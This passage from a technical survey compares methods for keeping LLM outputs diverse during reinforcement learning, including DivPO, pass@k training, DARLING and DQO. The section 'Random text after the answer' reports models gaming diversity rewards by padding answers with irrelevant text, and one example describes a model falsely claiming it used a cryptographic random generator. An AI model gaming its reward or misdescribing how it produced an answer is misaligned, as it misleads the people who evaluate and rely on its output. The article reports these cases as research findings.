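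Lanchantin and colleagues first prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times to generate a random character's first name, birthplace and occupation in a fixed format. The reward depended only on the format. The last column of the table is the product of the first two, which estimates how many different values each model produced per attribute.

| Model | Correctly formatted | Distinct values, as a share of these | Distinct values |
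|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.5% | 24.1% | about 1,100 |
| Online DPO | 99.99% | 8.5% | about 850 |
| Online DivPO | 99.8% | 54.1% | about 5,400 |

The percentages overstate DPO's loss of diversity and understate DivPO's gain, because the original model produced fewer than half as many usable characters and a longer list contains more repeats. A separate reward model rated DivPO's characters as highly as the original model's.

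Variety had a clearer downside in stories. Each trained model suggested keywords for a title, and the original Llama model wrote a paragraph from each of 16 suggestions.

| Source of keywords | Distinct words | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

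At ρ = 10%, DivPO recovered half the variety DPO had lost and gave up a little under half of DPO's gain in quality. With ρ at 30% or more, the stories were more varied than the original model's but scored lower.

### Rewarding unlikely correct answers

A developer can also keep the same method of choosing examples but give rare successes a higher reward. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), He, Fried and Welleck trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO and compared the probability of each correct proof before and after training. GRPO usually made likely proofs more likely, but almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones. They call this rank bias, and suspect that it comes from the optimiser, since GRPO's objective doesn't favour likely proofs.

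Their unlikeliness reward ranks the G proofs in a group from most likely (rank 1) to least likely (rank G) and sets

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\right),$$

where R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for an incorrect one. With 32 proofs, the most likely one earns 0.76 if it is correct and the least likely earns 1. An incorrect proof earns nothing, however unusual it is.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each proof's reward, so this small discount can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose 30 of the 32 proofs are correct and the two least likely are wrong. The average reward is 0.82, and the eight most likely correct proofs fall below it. Training then makes those eight less likely and the other 22 correct proofs more likely. If only half the proofs are correct, all the correct ones become more likely.

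He et al. gave each method 32 attempts at each of 9,600 training theorems and counted the theorems it solved. In the results below, the strong KL penalty is 0.10 and the weak one is 0.02.

| Method | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| GRPO, weak KL penalty | 7,860 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty, two passes over each batch | 8,008 |
| The same, with the unlikeliness reward | 8,065 |

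The full recipe solved 205 more theorems than ordinary GRPO, but 148 of these were gained without the unlikeliness reward. A second pass over each batch helps because likely proofs are the first to reach GRPO's clipping limit on probability increases, so later updates go to the rarer ones. On held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward substantially improved coverage with many attempts and slightly lowered success with one or two. Differential smoothing, described earlier, also gives larger rewards for rare correct answers, but it uses their probabilities instead of their ranks.

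### Training for pass@k

If a user will make k attempts and needs only one success, the developer can train the model directly for pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. On a problem that the model solves with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its slope with respect to p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 4, the slope is 3.9 when p is 1%, 0.5 when p is 50%, and 0.004 when p is 90%. The same small increase in p therefore raises pass@k much more on a problem the model rarely solves than on one it usually solves.

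Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, score groups of k answers by the best answer in each. To avoid sampling many separate groups, they derive the average result over every possible group of k from the N answers to a problem. If N⁻ of these are wrong, the average group reward and its standard deviation are

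$$\bar R = 1-\frac{\binom{N^-}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\bar R(1-\bar R)}.$$

The advantages, which determine how strongly training raises or lowers each answer, are then

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-\bar R}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1-\bar R-\frac{\binom{N^--1}{k-1}}{\binom{N-1}{k-1}}\right),$$

as *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) writes them. The table applies the formulas to eight answers.

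| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Pass@4, correct | Pass@4, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.52 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 |

Once fewer than four answers to a problem are wrong, every group of four includes a correct one, so training on that problem stops changing the model. This removes much of the late training in which, as shown earlier, common correct answers crowd out rare ones.

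Chen, Qin and colleagues argue that a model trained on pass@k will try k different solutions. On a single problem, pass@k doesn't reward this, because a model that always writes the same correct answer already has a perfect score. Variety raises pass@k when the model can't tell which method a problem needs. Suppose two problems look alike, but one can be solved only by method X and the other only by method Y. A model that always uses X solves one of the two, however many times it tries. A model that picks X or Y at random each time also solves one on average at the first attempt, but it has a 94% chance of solving each within four attempts. Pass@k training can therefore preserve alternatives that help find an answer, but it doesn't reward keeping two proof methods that always work on the same theorems.

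In one set of experiments, ordinary RLVR improved pass@1 early and then stalled. Training on pass@k kept improving pass@k without lowering pass@1. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) also concludes that maximising the best reward in a set, rather than the average, preserves diversity and solves more problems.

### Bonuses for rarely seen final answers

All these methods act on problems the model has solved at least once. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that training also reduces variety on problems the model has never solved. They counted the training questions that a model solved at least once during reinforcement learning, and compared this with the number solved by drawing as many answers from the model before this training. The model being trained solved more questions at first, but eventually fewer.

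After GRPO training, the model produced fewer distinct answers to unsolved questions than the untrained model did. GRPO's reward produces no update when every answer to a question is wrong, so training on the unsolved questions could not have caused this drop. The narrowing on solved questions carries over to unsolved ones through the model's shared weights.

Song and colleagues counteract this with bonuses based on the final answer alone. Even with many samples, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, so a program can easily count them. One bonus depends on N(a), the number of times that answer a has appeared during training:

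$$b(a) = \min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{1/N(a)}\right\} - b_0.$$

With b₀ set to 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer's first three appearances and negative after the fourth. Without b₀, the bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently improve its test results. A second bonus uses only the current batch and penalises each answer by the share of the batch that repeats it. If five of eight attempts end in "12", each of the five is repeated by four others, so it loses 4/8, or half a point, before weighting.

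The table gives average results on four mathematics benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on the MATH dataset.

| Training | Best pass@1 | Best pass@32 | Final pass@1 | Final pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.1 | 46.5 | 21.5 | 39.5 |
| With bonus for historically rare answers | 24.2 | 47.3 | 22.8 | 41.7 |
| With penalty for repeats in the batch | 24.1 | 46.7 | 23.8 | 42.6 |

Neither bonus reduced single-attempt accuracy here, and with the batch penalty, pass@32 fell late in training by about 4 points instead of 7. Stopping GRPO at its best point would have preserved more coverage than training to the end with either bonus.

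The extra variety consists mainly of different wrong answers. In batches of eight from a Qwen model, the batch penalty raised the number of distinct answers from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved questions and left it at 2.3 on solved ones. This variety is useful for search, but all correct solutions to a mathematics problem share one final answer, so the bonus cannot preserve different ways of reaching it.

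### Rewarding quality and variety together

When text has no final answer to count, developers need a way to measure whether two responses differ in meaning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to do this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Their method, DARLING, multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses in the batch that differ from it. In a batch of eight with three As, two Bs, and one each of C, D and H, B's reward falls to 0.9 × 6/7, or 0.77, which is below D's unchanged 0.8. The harmful answer, H, still scores 0 because its quality score is 0, whereas adding the two scores would have rewarded it for being different.

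Li and colleagues trained on 10,000 real user prompts. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following judged by a language model. It also shows the number of distinct responses on NoveltyBench, a benchmark of prompts that invite varied replies. "Normalised" means training divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the batch's rewards, as standard GRPO does.

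| Training | 8B win rate (%) | 8B distinct | 70B win rate (%) | 70B distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 5.28 | 44.6 | 2.95 |
| GRPO, normalised | 48.7 | 2.08 | 73.3 | 2.31 |
| GRPO, not normalised | 52.6 | 2.28 | – | – |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 4.34 | – | – |
| Unlikeliness reward | 45.6 | 3.53 | 69.5 | 3.15 |
| DARLING, normalised | 51.6 | 3.35 | – | – |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 | 80.4 | 4.26 |

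DivPO and the unlikeliness reward preserved more diversity than GRPO, but their win rates were 3 to 5 points lower. DARLING improved both diversity and win rate. On the smaller model, much of its advantage came from dropping normalisation, because normalisation turns tiny, perhaps meaningless differences in reward into full-sized updates. Best-of-n has a similar weakness, since it selects the highest-reward output even when the difference in reward is tiny.

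In mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING had an average pass@1 of 26.9%, compared with 23.4% under GRPO, and a pass@128 of 61.0%, compared with 53.4%. On hard technical prompts, however, the 8B model's win rate was 31.1% with DARLING and 33.9% with GRPO, though the margins of error overlap. The NoveltyBench scores may overstate DARLING's diversity, because the classifier that rewarded variety in training and the one that measured it were trained on the same human labels.

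Examples from the 70B model suggest another problem that might not show up in win rates. When asked four times to pick a number from 1 to 100, the original model always chose 53. After training, it chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, but three of the four replies included a claim that the number came from a cryptographic random number generator, although the set-up didn't provide one.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, score each batch of responses as a whole. Their method, DQO, builds a table of the similarities between the responses' embeddings and gives a higher reward when the table's determinant is larger. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². In a larger batch, it falls to zero if any two embeddings are identical, however different the others are. Training uses a slightly modified version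 that stays within bounds. The average distance between pairs of responses, by contrast, can be high even when some responses are identical. When asked for travel recommendations, a model trained on average distance mostly alternated between two cities, while a model trained on the determinant suggested a wide range of destinations.

On GSM8K, DQO had a higher pass@10 than GRPO (91.2% versus 87.9%) but a slightly lower pass@1 (76.3% versus 76.8%). On general instructions, with the weight on diversity set to 1, DQO scored higher than PPO on both quality and variety. Doubling the weight increased variety further but lowered its average quality score from 5.92 to 5.42, below PPO's 5.65.

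### Random text after the answer

A diversity bonus can also reward useless text. When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues combined DQO with a reward for correct final answers, the model learned to solve the problem to earn the reward, then add random or irrelevant text to earn the diversity bonus. They switched to a reward model that scores the whole response. Needing a reward model makes the method harder to use in mathematics, where verifiers are attractive mainly because they don't require one.

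Li and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they replaced their classifier with a count of new four-word sequences. After answering a geometry problem, the model added sections on what it had learned and how hard the question was. This problem didn't show up in pass@128, the usual measure of coverage, which was a point higher than GRPO's, while average pass@1 was 22.5% against GRPO's 23.4%. Measuring variety only up to the final answer would remove the incentive to add text after it. Song and colleagues guard against a related way of gaining a bonus, in which the model merely learns to write a different number at the end, by excluding the final answer's tokens from the update.

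### Maximising entropy with a minimum quality

The methods so far adjust a reward and leave the balance between quality and variety to a weight. A developer can instead fix the quality and ask for as much variety as possible:

$$\max_q\ H(q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y q(y)\,r(y) \ge r_{\min}.$$

If the limit is higher than the average reward of an even spread, the solution is

$$q(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')/\tau}},$$

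where τ is the value that makes the average reward equal r_min. Unlike the KL-regularised solution, this formula does not contain the base probabilities.

A limit on the average is risky when some outputs are harmful, because good answers can offset bad ones. The alternative is to require every output to pass a check, in which case entropy is highest when all acceptable answers are equally likely. The table compares both constraints with the filter, and with the point where training on DARLING's reward would converge given exact gradients and no KL penalty.

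| | Base | Filter | DARLING's reward | Highest entropy, average reward 0.72 | Highest entropy, every answer acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.084 | 0.178 | 0.250 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.278 | 0.389 | 0.297 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.215 | 0.211 | 0.250 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| H (harmful) | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Average reward | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
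| Entropy (nats) | 1.46 | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.52 | 1.39 |

The limit on average reward matches the filter's quality with more entropy, but one answer in 16 is harmful.

For real text, dropping the base distribution altogether would be a mistake. Far more strange texts than natural ones could pass most checks, so sampling evenly from all the texts that pass would produce mostly strange ones. A practical version has to measure entropy over kinds of answer, or keep some pull towards the base model, as Slocum and colleagues do by weighting entropy and cross-entropy separately.

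One reason to set a minimum quality, rather than a fixed weight on entropy, is that the right weight differs between tasks. In Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues' comparison, GRPO with an entropy bonus did better on GSM8K than GRPO alone or DQO, with a pass@1 of 77.0% and a pass@10 of 92.6%. On general instructions, the entropy bonus lowered the average quality score to 4.71, a point below PPO's. A minimum quality above 4.71 would have forced the general-instruction model to give up some entropy. These results make the idea plausible, but the comparison did not test a minimum quality.

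### Keeping diversity and adding it

In the table above, the filter and DARLING's reward produce distributions with almost the same entropy, yet A is the most common answer under one and the rarest under the other. An exact filter preserves only diversity that the base model already had, and it keeps the remaining answers in their original proportions. α-DPG aims at the same target. DivPO, DARLING and entropy maximisation aim at a flatter distribution and can produce more variety than the base model had.

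In an example from Li and colleagues' paper, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was asked four times which shop to try first for a leather wallet, and it answered "Amazon" every time. Filtering those replies would leave four identical recommendations. After training with DARLING, the model suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

Some of these gains in diversity may be variety that the models had after pretraining and lost in later training, rather than anything new. The starting models in these experiments had already been through supervised and preference training, which in the Olmo models removed about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Comparing the final models with the original pretrained ones, on good outputs only, would help to distinguish restored variety from new variety.

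Whether flattening is desirable depends on what the proportions represent. Readers lose little if a common plot becomes less common in generated stories, but a model that represents public opinion would become less accurate if training gave a view held by 2% of people the same share of outputs as one held by 60%.

### Which procedure suits which use?

When the goal is a single best answer, variety among the final outputs has little value, and the evidence favours best-of-n with a moderate number of samples, or ordinary reward training. Soft best-of-n is a reasonable compromise if the reward model is unreliable. The warning sign is that scores from human raters, or from a checker not used in selection, fall while the reward model's score keeps rising. A fall in entropy alone is a concern here only if the outputs will become training data.

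When a developer can make many attempts and has a checker, the checker should filter the outputs, and the main question is whether to train the model at all. Ordinary GRPO helps with a few attempts and can hurt with many. Better choices are α-DPG with a low α, differential smoothing, pass@k training, or giving penalties more weight than rewards, as Weighted-REINFORCE does. None of these has been tested extensively across model families, so the developer should plot pass@k for the trained and base models up to the number of attempts they plan to make. If the base model's curve crosses above the trained model's before that point, training has failed for this use. A developer who needs several different proofs should also count the distinct approaches.

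In open-ended writing, the safest way to preserve the model's existing diversity is to apply a lenient quality filter and choose at random among the outputs that pass. If the model is already too repetitive, DARLING has the best reported combination of quality and diversity, and DivPO is simpler for a developer who already uses DPO. The measurement to watch is the number of good responses that differ in meaning, both for one prompt and across prompts, as judged by people or by a classifier not used in training. If the number of distinct words rises while the number of distinct meanings stays flat or falls, that suggests padding.

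Rare, severe harms call for a filter that checks each finished output and redraws until one passes, because reward training with a KL penalty and best-of-n can both still produce harmful outputs, as shown earlier. The filter should come after any diversity training. Filtering alone makes a harm that the classifier misses at most 1/Z times as likely as before, while a bonus for rare outputs has no such limit and could make the unusual cases that the classifier has never seen more likely. The most important measurement is the share of harmful outputs that pass the filter, tested on examples that people have deliberately made hard to catch. Ordinary sampling is too weak a test, since 3,000 outputs with no harm are still compatible with a rate of one in 1,000. The share of harmless text that the filter rejects, measured separately for each dialect and subject, shows whether the filter is reducing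 the diversity of harmless outputs.
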